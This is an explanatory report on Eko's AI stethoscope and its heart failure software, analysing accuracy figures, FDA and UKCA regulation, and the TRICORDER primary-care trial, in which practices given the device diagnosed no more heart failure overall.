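Eko tested ELEFT on 3,456 adults who were having echocardiograms, 2,960 in the United States and 496 in India. The FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces gives a sensitivity of 74.7% (95% confidence interval 69.4% to 79.6%), a specificity of 77.5% (75.9% to 79.0%) and a positive predictive value of 25.7%. Eko Health reports an AUROC of 0.835.

Guo and colleagues published the American results separately, which makes it possible to work out roughly how the software performed in India.

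| | United States | India (calculated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 2,960 | 496 | 3,456 |
| Low ejection fraction | 210 (7%) | 131 (26%) | 341 (10%) |
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | about 71% | 74.7% |
| Specificity | 78.3% | about 71% | 77.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.3% | about 46% | 25.7% |

The software seems to have been less accurate in India, although the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. But a positive result there was more than twice as likely to be correct, because low ejection fraction was nearly four times as common. The overall figure of 25.7% is therefore too high for American heart scan patients, and even more so for people visiting a GP.

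These results leave out 307 people whose ECG was too poor to analyse. About 44 of them had a low ejection fraction, calculated from the published percentages. The ECG was unusable in 13% of patients with a low ejection fraction, compared with about 8% of the others. When these patients are included, the software detected about 222 of the 341 patients with a low ejection fraction, or 65%, from a single recording. A doctor can repeat a failed recording, so the detection rate in practice should be between 65% and 75%, if the patients are similar.

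Among the Americans with a low ejection fraction, 55% already had a diagnosis of heart muscle disease, a category in which Guo and colleagues include heart failure. In general practice, the device is meant to find people without a diagnosis, but the study does not report separately how well the device identified them.

The reference test is also imperfect. When two readers independently measured ejection fraction from the same scans of 194 patients, their agreement was 0.706 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the software's apparent errors near the 40% limit may therefore be errors in reading the scan.

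### Who gets the false alarms

In the American data, false alarms were more common in older people and much more common in people whose hearts conduct impulses abnormally.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 51 to 70 | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| Over 70 | 81.8% | 70.7% |
| Permanent atrial fibrillation | 100% | 50.0% |
| Pacemaker | 87.3% | 41.1% |
| Left bundle branch block | 93.9% | 28.2% |

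In left bundle branch block, the impulse cannot use its normal fast route into the left ventricle, so it arrives late through ordinary muscle. This lengthens the QRS complex. Many pacemakers have a similar effect because they start the beat from an unusual place. A long QRS complex is also a sign of a weak ventricle, so the software has trouble telling which of these patients have one.

Of the people the software wrongly flagged, 49% had a long QRS complex, compared with 13% of those it correctly cleared. This difference is the best available clue to what the ECG network has learned. A long QRS complex, or something that goes with it, probably raises the score considerably.

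A positive result adds very little information when a doctor already knows that the patient has left bundle branch block. About 25% of patients with the block had a low ejection fraction, compared with 30% of those who also had a positive result.

The software does more than infer weak pumping from a patient's general health. Age, sex, body mass index and the presence of a pacemaker together gave an AUROC of only 0.71, compared with 0.85 for the software. Adding these factors to the software's result raised the AUROC only to 0.87.

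The most impressive results come from younger people. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and Speranza-Sánchez, 2026) reports that screening with an AI stethoscope doubled diagnoses of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease in a Nigerian trial of nearly 1,200 pregnant women and new mothers. Eko Health reports an AUROC of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 100%. The specificity was no better than usual, at 79.4%, so about one in five women with healthy hearts would still get a false alarm. Few young women have conduction faults or have had a heart attack, which may make a failing heart easier to detect. Most patients on whom British GPs would use the device are much older.

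Mayo's researchers found that people whom the original twelve-lead network had wrongly flagged were about four times as likely to develop a low ejection fraction later as those it had correctly cleared. The ECG may change before the heart's pumping weakens, so some false alarms may be early warnings. Nobody has shown that telling such patients about their result improves their health, and most studies of the stethoscope have not followed patients long enough to check whether false alarms from a single lead also predict a later low ejection fraction.

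### What a positive result means

The test results come from people whom a doctor had already referred for a heart scan. The table applies ELEFT's sensitivity and specificity to a similar group of 1,000 people, where 10% have a low ejection fraction, and to another 1,000 where only 2% do.

| | 10% have it | 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with a low ejection fraction | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 75 | 15 |
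| Missed | 25 | 5 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 200 | about 220 |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 6% |
| Flagged people to check for each case found | about 4 | about 16 |

The second column is probably closer to general practice, but the right percentage depends on which patients the doctor examines. In Mayo's randomised trial, doctors found an ejection fraction of 50% or less in about 2% of primary care patients. The figure should be higher among people with breathlessness or swollen ankles, and much lower if a GP uses the device on everyone. Only 0.28% of the British volunteers in Hughes and colleagues' study had an ejection fraction below 35%, and at that rate about one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

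Sixteen checks per case is tolerable if most are NT-proBNP tests and only patients with a raised level go on to a scan. But the stethoscope and the blood test may share some errors. For example, atrial fibrillation raises NT-proBNP and also makes ELEFT more likely to give a false alarm.

The FDA summary warns that a negative result does not rule out a low ejection fraction. In the 2% group, about 5 of the 764 people with negative results (0.7%) would still have the condition. That is lower than the 2% before the test, but the software would have missed a quarter of the people who have it.

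It is unclear which version of the software the British practices used in TRICORDER. Eko Health presents the London study as an independent validation of the FDA-cleared product, although the network tested in London did not use heart sounds. The company also says the London results led the NHS and Imperial College to expand the device's use to more than 100 clinics, but does not say which software those clinics received.

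At the London cut-off of 0.341, the ECG-only network would correctly flag 17 people in the 2% group and wrongly flag about 300. ELEFT would correctly flag 15 and wrongly flag about 220. With either one, most positive results in general practice would be wrong.

### Heart failure with a "normal" result

ELEFT labels every ejection fraction above 40% "normal", so a normal result does not rule out heart failure. If someone with the preserved form of the disease visits a GP because of breathlessness, the app may correctly report "Normal Ejection Fraction Detected".

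Fuat estimates that 63% of people diagnosed with heart failure in England have the reduced form. At that rate, ELEFT would correctly flag about 47 of every 100 people with heart failure. If only half have the reduced form, ELEFT would correctly flag about 37.

Some of the others would get a positive result anyway. In Guo and colleagues' figures, the software flagged about half of the people with an ejection fraction of 41% to 49%. These results count as false alarms in the test, but a follow-up scan could lead to a useful diagnosis. The software also flagged about 18% of people with an ejection fraction of 50% or more, but nothing in the data suggests that it picked out those with the preserved form of heart failure.

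The practical danger is that a GP falsely reassured by a "normal" stethoscope result could skip the NT-proBNP test and miss heart failure with preserved ejection fraction. A breathless patient needs that test whatever the result.

Other researchers are trying to close this gap. Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist's *AI tool detects hard-to-identify heart dysfunction from standard ECGs* (2026) describes a model that sorts ECGs into four groups: reduced, mid-range and preserved forms of heart dysfunction, and no dysfunction. The team developed it with more than 1 million ECGs and built a version that needs only one lead. They tested it on more than 72,000 ECGs from another centre, but HealthDay's *AI can accurately detect left ventricular dysfunction from electrocardiograms* (2026) describes those patients as children. If so, the test is a poor check on software for a disease that mostly affects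 older adults. The model is not part of Eko's software.

### The October 2026 comparison with cardiologists

*AI Stethoscope Detects Heart Failure Better Than Cardiologists* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a study in the journal NEJM AI. The study's software combines a transformer with a convolutional network and analyses heart sounds from four positions together with a single-lead ECG. In 100 patients, it correctly judged whether the ejection fraction was low 82% of the time, while cardiologists' combined verdict was right 62% of the time.

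The design resembles Eko's, but Yesil does not name the manufacturer. The study may have used another company's device, so his report is not evidence about the DUO.

The headline is also exaggerated, because the software looks only for a low ejection fraction, which cardiologists don't normally judge by examining the chest. Accuracy is a misleading measure here too, because fewer than one in ten patients in the study's main groups had a low ejection fraction. A doctor who called every patient in those groups normal would have been right more than 90% of the time. The 62% and 82% figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 100 patients had the condition.

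The result from 964 patients at other centres is more informative. In this group, the software had an AUROC of 0.904, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 74.2%. Recordings from two positions gave almost the same AUROC (0.903), which supports the London finding that a second position is worth the extra time and suggests that a third and fourth add little. But because 7.6% of these patients had a low ejection fraction, only about 22% of the software's positive results would have been correct.

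## What American and British regulators authorised (2015 to 2026)

American and British regulators allow doctors to use all three of the DUO's algorithms, even though most positive heart failure results in general practice would probably be wrong. Neither country requires manufacturers of such devices to show that patients are diagnosed earlier or live longer.

### What a 510(k) clearance means

Eko's products reached the American market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law on medical devices. The manufacturer tells the FDA that it intends to sell a device and names at least one similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The FDA then decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent". To qualify, the new device must have the same intended use. Its technology can differ if this raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the manufacturer's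 data show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

The CORE 300, Eko's newest stethoscope, is a simple example. In the summary the FDA published (2026), Eko compares it with the CORE. Both amplify, filter and transmit body sounds, but the new model also has a display and calculates heart rate. Eko argued that the calculation uses the same sounds the CORE picks up, and supported this with laboratory and software tests. The FDA cleared the device 62 days after receiving the application.

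The comparison is less straightforward for software that interprets recordings. Eko's 2020 rhythm and murmur software had four predicates, according to the summary reproduced by Innolitics. One detected murmurs, another recognised atrial fibrillation, and a third measured the delay between electrical and mechanical events. No single predicate did all of this, but Eko argued that each function already existed in one of them. In 2022 this software became a predicate for Eko's next murmur software, EMAS, alongside a competitor's eMurmur ID. EMAS then became the predicate for EFAST in 2025. A product can end up quite different from the first in such a chain, although each closely resembles the one before it.

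The predicate for ELEFT, the heart failure software, was an algorithm from the American company Anumana that analyses twelve-lead ECGs. The summary that Innolitics reproduces describes the two products' inputs as "similar", although the DUO records only one lead. The products are probably related, since both companies have licences from the Mayo Clinic. Anumana tells doctors not to use its algorithm when a pacemaker is controlling the heartbeat, but ELEFT's permitted use has no such exclusion, even though false alarms are common in people with pacemakers.

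The FDA did consider accuracy. According to Innolitics, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for EMAS had to be above 75%, and the software met that target for both sensitivity and specificity. ELEFT would have missed it, because the lower end of its interval for sensitivity was 69.4%. A target for murmurs may not suit a condition that is harder to detect, so this doesn't mean the FDA was careless.

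However, these tests compared the software's results with experts' opinions or heart scans. They did not measure whether patients did better when a doctor saw the results. TRICORDER came closer to measuring that, and Medcalf reports no significant overall increase in heart failure diagnoses. Accuracy seems a defensible standard for allowing sales of a tool that only prompts further tests, but it is a much weaker reason for a health service to buy the tool for every GP surgery.

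The FDA's letters to Eko also cite a rule under which a company that presents clearance as official approval is "misbranding" its device. The stethoscope is cleared, so news reports that call it "FDA-approved" are inaccurate.

### The American clearances

The table is based on FDA documents and, for the DUO, on Eko's user manual. The first two digits of each FDA number are the year of the application.

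| Cleared | Product | Permitted use | Patients | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2015 | CORE (K151319) | Amplify, filter, store and share body sounds | Adults and children, in the wording of a later clearance (K200776) | The CORE itself |
| 19 May 2017 | DUO (K170874) | Amplify, filter and transfer body sounds and a single-lead ECG | Adults and children, but not infants under 10 kg | The DUO itself |
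| 15 January 2020 | Rhythm and murmur software (K192004) | Detect murmurs, atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm; measure heart rate and two time intervals | Adults | DUO and CORE |
| 29 June 2022 | EMAS (K213794) | Detect murmurs, classify them as innocent or structural, and report their timing | Adults and children | DUO and CORE |
| 28 March 2024 | ELEFT (K233409) | Help identify an ejection fraction of 40% or less | Adults at risk of heart failure | DUO |
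| 12 August 2025 | EFAST (K251494) | Detect structural murmurs, atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm; calculate heart rate | Adults and children for murmurs, adults for rhythm | Eko stethoscopes; tested on the CORE and CORE 500 |
| 23 July 2026 | CORE 300 (K261694) | Amplify, filter and transmit body sounds; calculate heart rate | Adults and children | The CORE 300 itself |

HIT Consultant's *FDA Clears Next Generation Stethoscope Eko Core* (2015) described the first of these as a "next generation digital stethoscope", but to clear it, the FDA had to find it equivalent to a device already on sale.

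The DUO's clearance covers recording and displaying signals, and Eko needed separate clearances for the software that interprets them. A doctor has to observe both sets of limits. For example, EMAS is for children as well as adults, but a doctor should not use it with a DUO on a small baby, because the DUO's weight limit still applies.

The wording about human supervision has become looser. Under the 2020 wording, results were meaningful only together with a physician's own reading of the recording. Under the 2022 wording, a "clinician" could use the result alongside their own judgement. Under the wording the FDA published for EFAST, a healthcare professional or someone supervised by one can use the software, which makes it easier for nurses and assistants to do the examination. All three versions still rule out using the software as the only basis for a diagnosis.

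Eko Health announced that EFAST "is indicated to detect" murmurs and atrial fibrillation "with greater specificity", but the permitted use contains no such comparison. In the FDA summary, EFAST had a lower specificity for atrial fibrillation than the 2020 software, and its small gain over EMAS for murmurs could be due to chance.

### From breakthrough status to clearance

In December 2019, Eko announced that the FDA had granted "breakthrough" status to its heart failure algorithm. The FDA offers this status to products that may have significant advantages over existing ways of treating or diagnosing a disease, so the status is not evidence that a product works. According to Health Data Management, the aim is to give patients timely access while keeping the legal standards for clearance.

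Clearance took another four years and three months, but the FDA's review took less than six months of that. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows that the agency received the application on 6 October 2023 and decided on 28 March 2024. By then, Eko had also added heart sound analysis.

Eko may have been waiting for a suitable predicate, because it would have had trouble naming an equivalent product before Anumana's algorithm and Viz HCM were on the market. Anumana's algorithm has a 2023 application number. Viz HCM is another company's software for detecting abnormally thick heart muscle, and the FDA still officially uses a description of it to define the category that includes Eko's and Anumana's products.

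The FDA record also shows that ELEFT has no "predetermined change control plan", which would let Eko update the software in agreed ways without applying again. Eko therefore needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would probably include retraining the networks on many more patients. The software should stay much the same between clearances, but improvements will take longer to reach doctors.

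### The limits on the heart failure software

ELEFT's clearance comes with stricter conditions than the others:

- **Patients:** They must be adults at risk of heart failure. The FDA gives coronary artery disease, diabetes, heart muscle disease, high blood pressure and obesity as examples.
- **Recordings:** The software may analyse only recordings from the DUO.
- **Operators:** The recordings must come from "healthcare professionals or other operators with at least 5 years experience" of gathering clinical data.
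- **Positive results:** These are not a diagnosis. The doctor should consider an echocardiogram or a referral to a cardiologist.
- **Negative results:** These do not rule out a low ejection fraction.
- **Known heart failure:** Doctors should not use the software to monitor the disease.

The first condition covers many patients, because high blood pressure alone qualifies someone and 71% of the people in Eko's official test had it. But it excludes routine use on healthy young adults, among whom almost every alarm would be false.

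The operator rule is ambiguous, because the requirement for five years of experience could apply to everyone or only to people who are not healthcare professionals. If it applies to everyone, a newly qualified nurse could not make the recording. Medical students made some of the recordings in the 2021 London study, so that study does not suggest that five years of experience is essential.

In March 2024, the FDA described ELEFT as "solely" for the DUO, but Eko Health's May 2024 manual lists the CORE 500 as compatible too. Manufacturers can make some changes without a new FDA clearance, and Eko may have decided that adding the CORE 500 was one of them. However, all the test results in the manual come from the DUO.

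In its 2024 manual, Eko Health warns doctors not to adjust medicines because of a result, not to use the software in place of an echocardiogram, and not to skip follow-up because the software found nothing. These warnings were missing from the October 2023 edition, which the company published before the American clearance. The FDA's review probably prompted at least some of them.

Both editions also claim that the software's sensitivity and specificity are "the same or better" than those of any other available screening method. That is hard to reconcile with the higher figures for software that analyses twelve-lead ECGs, although those figures come from different patients.

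The name ELEFT can also cause confusion. Anumana's *Instructions for Use ECG Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT)* (2023) describes a program for patients with known or suspected covid-19. The program analyses twelve-lead ECGs, so its permitted use does not apply to the stethoscope.

### The CORE 300

Eko launched the CORE 300 in October 2026, three months after its clearance. *Eko Health Launches CORE 300* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a doctor switches between ordinary and electronic listening by twisting the chestpiece. Unlike the DUO, the CORE 300 allows ordinary listening even when its battery is empty. In electronic mode, it amplifies sounds up to 35 times, reduces background noise and shows the heart rate on a small screen.

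The CORE 300, however, has no ECG electrodes, so it cannot provide the signal that Eko's software needs to detect atrial fibrillation or a low ejection fraction. It keeps only one of the DUO's three functions, murmur detection. A British practice that replaced its DUOs with this model would lose the function that TRICORDER was mainly designed to test.

The FDA's July clearance of the CORE 300 covers amplifying, filtering and transmitting sounds and calculating heart rate. It does not cover AI that detects disease, although Pennic calls the device an "FDA-cleared AI stethoscope" in the headline. Murmur detection needs separately cleared software, presumably EFAST in the United States. Members of the public can buy the CORE 300 without a prescription, but EFAST is for prescription use only.

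Eko plans to sell the CORE 300 in Canada, the UK and some EU countries. It is unclear which murmur software British buyers would get, because Eko labels its EFAST manual for the United States only.

### What the UKCA mark means

A manufacturer can put the UKCA mark on a device after showing that the device meets the requirements of British medical device law. The manufacturer does not have to show that it is equivalent to an older device. The mark means that the device works properly and is acceptably safe when used as intended. Like a 510(k) clearance, it does not mean that the device improves patients' health.

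The amount of checking depends on the risk class. *Medical devices regulations* gives these examples:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| I, lowest risk | Spectacle frames, ordinary adhesive bandages |
| IIa | Hearing aids, suture needles |
| IIb | Ventilators, surgical lasers |
| III, highest risk | Pacemakers, artificial hips |

Kelshiker and colleagues put the DUO and its algorithms in Class IIa. Hearing aids are in the same class, because the classes reflect the harm a device could do, not how complicated it is. Similar products can fall into different classes. NICE's *Information about the technologies* lists two AI programs that measure the heart on ultrasound scans, Ligence Heart in Class IIa and Us2.ai in Class IIb.

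An approved body, not the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), certifies Class IIa devices. Approved bodies are independent organisations, and the manufacturer chooses which one to use. According to *Medical devices how to comply with the legal requirements*, the approved body reviews the clinical and scientific data, the manufacturing process and the company's quality controls. If the device passes, the body issues a certificate and the manufacturer can add the mark. The MHRA decides which organisations can act as approved bodies, audits them and keeps a register of devices on the British market.

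Kelshiker and colleagues' statement that the stethoscope has "full regulatory (MHRA) approval" is a little misleading, because the MHRA oversees the system but an approved body would have assessed the evidence. Neither the protocol nor Eko's announcement of the mark names that body. Eko's October 2023 manual lists Emergo Consulting (UK) as the "UK Responsible Person", which is the representative a foreign manufacturer needs in Britain and does not certify its products.

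British law also does not require a public summary of the evidence like the one the FDA publishes. The American documents and Eko's manuals describe how Eko tested ELEFT, but outsiders cannot see which results the approved body found convincing.

Great Britain accepts medical devices with the European CE mark as well as those with the UKCA mark, though in some cases only until 30 June 2030, according to *Approved bodies for medical devices*. The government has consulted on changing the UKCA rules and on "international reliance", which means using decisions by regulators abroad. Its *Response to international reliance UKCA marking and in vitro diagnostic devices consultation* presents the reforms as a way to support both economic growth and patient safety.

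### Britain before the United States

TRICORDER began while the FDA was still reviewing ELEFT:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October 2023 | The FDA receives Eko's application for ELEFT |
| October 2023 | Eko publishes a manual that names its British representative |
| 25 October 2023 | TRICORDER starts, according to its registry entry |
| 6 November 2023 | Eko announces the UKCA mark and the British rollout |
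| 28 March 2024 | The FDA clears ELEFT |

Eko Health (2023) announced the marks for all three algorithms together, without dating each one. All three marks were in place by 6 November 2023, and presumably by the start of the trial, but the rhythm and murmur software may have had theirs earlier. British practices were joining the trial about five months before American doctors could use the heart failure algorithm in ordinary care.

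Each country makes its own decision, so this was not improper. It also doesn't show that Britain was less careful, because Eko applied to the FDA only weeks before the trial began. But practices that joined early probably started without the extra warnings in the 2024 manual.

The October 2023 manual, evidently written for Britain, describes a version of ELEFT that analyses heart sounds as well as the ECG. The British practices in the trial therefore probably had that version, not the ECG-only network from the London study. For atrial fibrillation, Eko's announcement quotes the results of the 2020 test, which suggests that the trial used the 2020 algorithm.

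Because the device carried the mark and doctors would be using it for its authorised purpose, Kelshiker and colleagues did not need written consent from each patient. Verbal consent was enough, as for any other physical examination.

The October 2023 manual describes ELEFT as software for patients at risk of heart failure, much as the later American clearance does. Yet the trial had no entry criteria for patients and let clinicians use the stethoscope at their discretion. Whether the device was used within its authorised purpose therefore depended on which patients each clinician chose, although local NHS leaders had approved a guideline on using it and acting on its results.

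### No national guidance on AI stethoscopes

A UKCA mark lets a company sell a device in Britain. NICE separately advises the NHS on whether a device is worth buying, weighing its effectiveness against its cost. NICE does not appear to have issued guidance on AI stethoscopes.

The closest guidance from NICE, last reviewed in May 2026, covers AI that helps staff analyse echocardiograms when diagnosing or monitoring heart failure. It does not assess the DUO. One of the products it includes, Us2.ai, comes from EKO Pte Ltd, a different company from Eko Health.

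Kelshiker and colleagues designed TRICORDER to meet NICE's evidence standards for digital health products, hoping the results would support buying the stethoscope across the NHS.

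## What happened when family doctors used it (2023 to 2026)

In the TRICORDER trial, practices that received the DUO diagnosed no more heart failure over 12 months than practices that carried on as usual, which was not the result the researchers had hoped to take to the NHS. But doctors diagnosed heart failure more than twice as often in patients they examined with the DUO as in apparently similar patients elsewhere. These results conflict less than they seem to, because doctors used the device on fewer than 2% of their patients and chose which ones.

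### How the trial worked

Kelshiker and colleagues randomly assigned whole practices rather than individual patients. This suits a tool that sits in every consulting room, since a doctor can't easily ignore it for half of the patients. The table shows the two groups as Hinze reports them in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*.

| | Given the DUO | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Practices | 96 | 109 |
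| Registered patients | 701,933 | 851,242 |
| Average age | 44.5 | 43.5 |

The researchers planned to recruit in urban North West London and rural North Wales. But Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) places all 205 practices in north west London, so the results may come entirely from a city.

Clinicians had one training session and no targets, and they could choose which patients to examine with the stethoscope. Kelshiker and colleagues wanted to disrupt ordinary work as little as possible, but they acknowledged in the protocol that asking so little of doctors might limit sustained use. The team planned to email one clinician in each practice every six months with the number of positive results and what had happened to those patients.

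The researchers counted diagnoses from the codes that doctors and hospitals enter in health records. The two main outcomes were the number of new heart failure diagnoses and the ratio of diagnoses made through hospital admission to those made in the community. Using existing records let the researchers cover every registered patient without extra paperwork. But the codes rarely specify whether the ejection fraction is reduced or preserved, so the researchers had to count all heart failure, including the types that the software doesn't test for, which makes any effect of the device harder to see.

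The trial's main funder was the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which distributes public money. In drafts of the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues also list funding from a national award for AI in health care, the British Heart Foundation and Imperial Health Charity. According to the protocol, Eko had no part in the trial's design or analysis, but the drafts include a disclosure that Nicholas Peters, the trial's senior author, advises the company. The other authors declared no interests.

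### What doctors were to do with a result

Local NHS leaders approved a flowchart for the heart failure result. The next step depended on whether the doctor already suspected heart failure.

| Doctor's suspicion | DUO result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects heart failure | Low ejection fraction | NT-proBNP blood test; above 400, urgent specialist review and start treatment |
| Suspects heart failure | Normal | NT-proBNP blood test; then the ordinary national route |
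| Little or no suspicion | Low ejection fraction | NT-proBNP blood test; above 400, urgent specialist review and start treatment; below 400, usual care |
| Little or no suspicion | Normal | Usual care |

A doctor who suspected heart failure was to order the blood test whatever the DUO showed. This protects patients with the preserved form of the disease from false reassurance. If doctors followed the flowchart, the device could therefore add diagnoses mainly among people nobody had suspected of having heart failure. For patients whose doctors already suspected it, the device could only speed up the review, by making it urgent rather than routine when the blood level was between 400 and 2,000.

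However, Lawson and colleagues' data from England show that doctors often skip the blood test. A positive stethoscope result could therefore also help by prompting a test the doctor should have ordered anyway.

The flowchart's boldest step is starting treatment before a heart scan. If the DUO reported a low ejection fraction and NT-proBNP was above 400, the GP could prescribe low doses of heart failure medicines, chosen according to kidney function, heart rate and blood pressure. This could spare patients weeks without treatment while they waited for a specialist. But atrial fibrillation can make both tests misleading, so some people whose hearts pumped normally might have started medicines for a weak heart. Eko's 2024 manual warns doctors not to adjust medicines based on the software's result, though the flowchart also required a raised NT-proBNP.

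The flowchart has no steps for the other two findings. The usual next step is a standard ECG for possible atrial fibrillation and an echocardiogram for a suspicious murmur.

### The main result

The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the DUO practices was 0.94 times the rate in the usual-care practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, quotes these figures from the Lancet paper in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). They come from an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient registered at a practice, whether or not a doctor used the device on them. Because this analysis compares the practices as they were randomly assigned, the two groups should differ only by chance and by having the DUO.

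As Lumley points out, the upper end of the interval is an increase of only 2%. Kelshiker and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 0.62 to 0.79 diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year. This is a 27% increase, though they call it 22%, apparently because they divided by the higher rate. An effect of that size is therefore very unlikely. Diagnoses did not rise even though doctors knew they were in a trial about heart disease, which might by itself have made them look for it more.

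Medcalf gives the raw counts. Combining them with Hinze's patient numbers gives a lower ratio than the published one:

| | Given the DUO | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New heart failure diagnoses | 1,342 | 1,984 |
| Per 1,000 registered patients | 1.91 | 2.33 |

The ratio of these rates is 0.82. Neither Medcalf nor Hinze explains why the published figure is 0.94. Neither ratio points to a benefit.

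Hinze also reports no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease, and no significant shift of heart failure diagnoses from hospital to the community. Kelshiker and colleagues had estimated a saving of £2,500 for each patient diagnosed in the community, but the trial provides no evidence that buying the device would produce such savings for the NHS.

### The patients whom doctors examined

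The favourable figures come from a second analysis. The researchers matched patients who were examined with the DUO at least once to similar patients from the usual-care practices.

| New diagnoses | Ratio, examined to matched patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

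In Imperial's 2026 account, Medcalf describes the first result as "nearly twice as many" heart failure cases, although 2.33 is more than twice. Patients who were examined also got their diagnoses sooner.

The researchers presented these figures at a European Society of Cardiology meeting in August 2025, and the BBC and the Guardian reported that the device had worked well. Lumley notes that the trial had already finished by then. The main result did not come out until January 2026.

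Lumley objects that the second analysis is no longer randomised evidence. Practices were randomly assigned to get the DUO, but doctors chose which patients to examine with it. A doctor is more likely to listen to the heart of someone who is breathless than of someone with a sore knee, and the breathless patient is more likely to have heart failure whatever stethoscope the doctor uses. The matched patients needed only to have had one face-to-face appointment, for any reason, with or without a stethoscope examination.

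Matching can correct for differences that appear in health records, such as age or high blood pressure, but not for what a doctor notices and doesn't record. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 2% of people with suspicious symptoms are diagnosed with heart failure within a year, compared with 0.5% of people without them, and that the DUO has no effect on anyone.

| | Examined | Matched |
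|---|---|---|
| Share with suspicious symptoms | 80% | 20% |
| Share diagnosed within a year | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The examined patients have 2.1 times as many diagnoses, close to the ratio in the trial, even though the device had no effect. The real groups may have been better matched than these, but nobody can tell from the records alone.

The high ratio for atrial fibrillation is open to the same doubt. An irregular pulse is easy to feel, and a doctor who feels one has good reason to use a stethoscope that records an ECG. But a real effect is more plausible here than for heart failure, because the ECG shows the abnormal rhythm directly and the doctor can act on it the same day. The figures don't show how much of the ratio each explanation accounts for.

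According to StatsChat, the researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to the health records they needed. Leaving out the rest further weakens the analysis. If doctors recorded details more carefully for patients who worried them, the patients included would have more disease than those left out.

Lumley thinks the difference could be a real benefit, and he credits the researchers and The Lancet with putting the randomised analysis first in the paper. But he criticises the journal for announcing in its publicity that AI stethoscopes "show promise".

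### Could low use have hidden a benefit?

The researchers reply that the device performed well but doctors did not use it enough. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* attributes the disappointing total mainly to inconsistent use. Patrik Bachtiger, one of the trial's two first authors, told Medcalf that such tools can support earlier detection only if doctors use them and practices build them into everyday work.

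Use was low. Doctors performed 12,725 examinations with the DUO in practices with 701,933 registered patients. Even if every examination was of a different person, only 1.8% of patients were examined with the device, so it could not have detected disease in the other 98%.

It is possible to estimate how much the total should have risen if the device really had the effect that the second analysis suggests:

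expected overall ratio = 1 + s × (r − 1)

Here r is the device's true effect on diagnoses among examined patients, and s is the share of the practices' heart failure diagnoses that would have come from those patients without the device. The share would be 1.8% if the examined patients had an average risk of heart failure, and about 9% if they had five times that risk.

| Risk of examined patients | Overall ratio if r is 2.33 | Overall ratio if r is 1.28 |
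|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Three times the average | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Five times the average | 1.12 | 1.03 |

The trial's upper limit was 1.02. A true ratio of 2.33 fits that limit only if the examined patients had roughly average risk, and their risk was almost certainly higher. The average registered patient was 44, while the average age at a heart failure diagnosis is 76. In a comment under Lumley's post, Florian Klinglmueller quotes the paper's description of the examined patients as older, with more high blood pressure and kidney disease. If they had even three times the average risk, a real doubling should have raised the total by more than the trial's results allow.

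An effect at the bottom of the confidence interval, 1.28, would have raised the total by 1% to 3%, which the trial could easily have missed. Low use may therefore have hidden a modest benefit, but probably not a doubling. This calculation is rough because it assumes that nobody was examined twice and that the two groups of practices would otherwise have had the same rate of diagnosis.

Another difficulty with the reply is that practices used the stethoscope more than twice as often as the minimum Kelshiker and colleagues had planned for. They had expected each practice to examine at least 60 eligible patients a year, and they planned to intervene if average use fell below five recordings a month. The practices averaged about 133 examinations a year, or 11 a month, although this was still low compared with the number of patients.

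The plan was very optimistic. The researchers hoped heart failure diagnoses would rise from about 17 to 22 per practice. With 60 examinations per practice, one in every 12 would have had to reveal a case the practice would otherwise have missed.

EAGLE, the Mayo Clinic's trial of its twelve-lead software, avoided much of this problem, and doctors using the software found more patients with a low ejection fraction. The software analysed ECGs that patients were having anyway, so doctors had nothing extra to do. The researchers also compared only patients who had had an ECG, instead of everyone registered with a practice. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review, reports that doctors used the results to direct heart scans to the patients at highest risk. In a second trial, on hospital wards, doctors also found more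 cases, mainly because alerts led them to consult cardiologists more often. Neither trial tested whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

A similar design could settle the argument about the DUO. Doctors would record every eligible patient with the device, and a computer would randomly decide whether the doctor saw the software's result. Doctors would have chosen to examine everyone in both groups, so a difference in diagnoses would be due to the software.

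### Why doctors stopped using it

Digital Health reports that, after 12 months, 70% of the practices that had received the DUO (about 67 of 96) had stopped using it or used it only infrequently. The average of 11 examinations a month per practice therefore combines a minority of regular users with many practices that used the device little. Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 clinicians used it, which works out at about 13 examinations each, or roughly one a month.

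Mihir Kelshiker, the other first author, gave Medcalf two reasons. The device added steps to routine care, and it did not connect well with practices' electronic records. Unlike an ordinary stethoscope, the DUO requires a phone and a clear signal, and the doctor has to wait for the analysis. If the result does not reach the patient's record automatically, the doctor also has to type it in. A GP appointment in England typically lasts about ten minutes, so even an extra minute or two is noticeable.

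A doctor who uses the device once a month will also rarely see it detect heart failure that nobody suspected, and will see more false alarms than true ones. This could help explain why use declined over time, though it is an inference and not a reason the researchers report.

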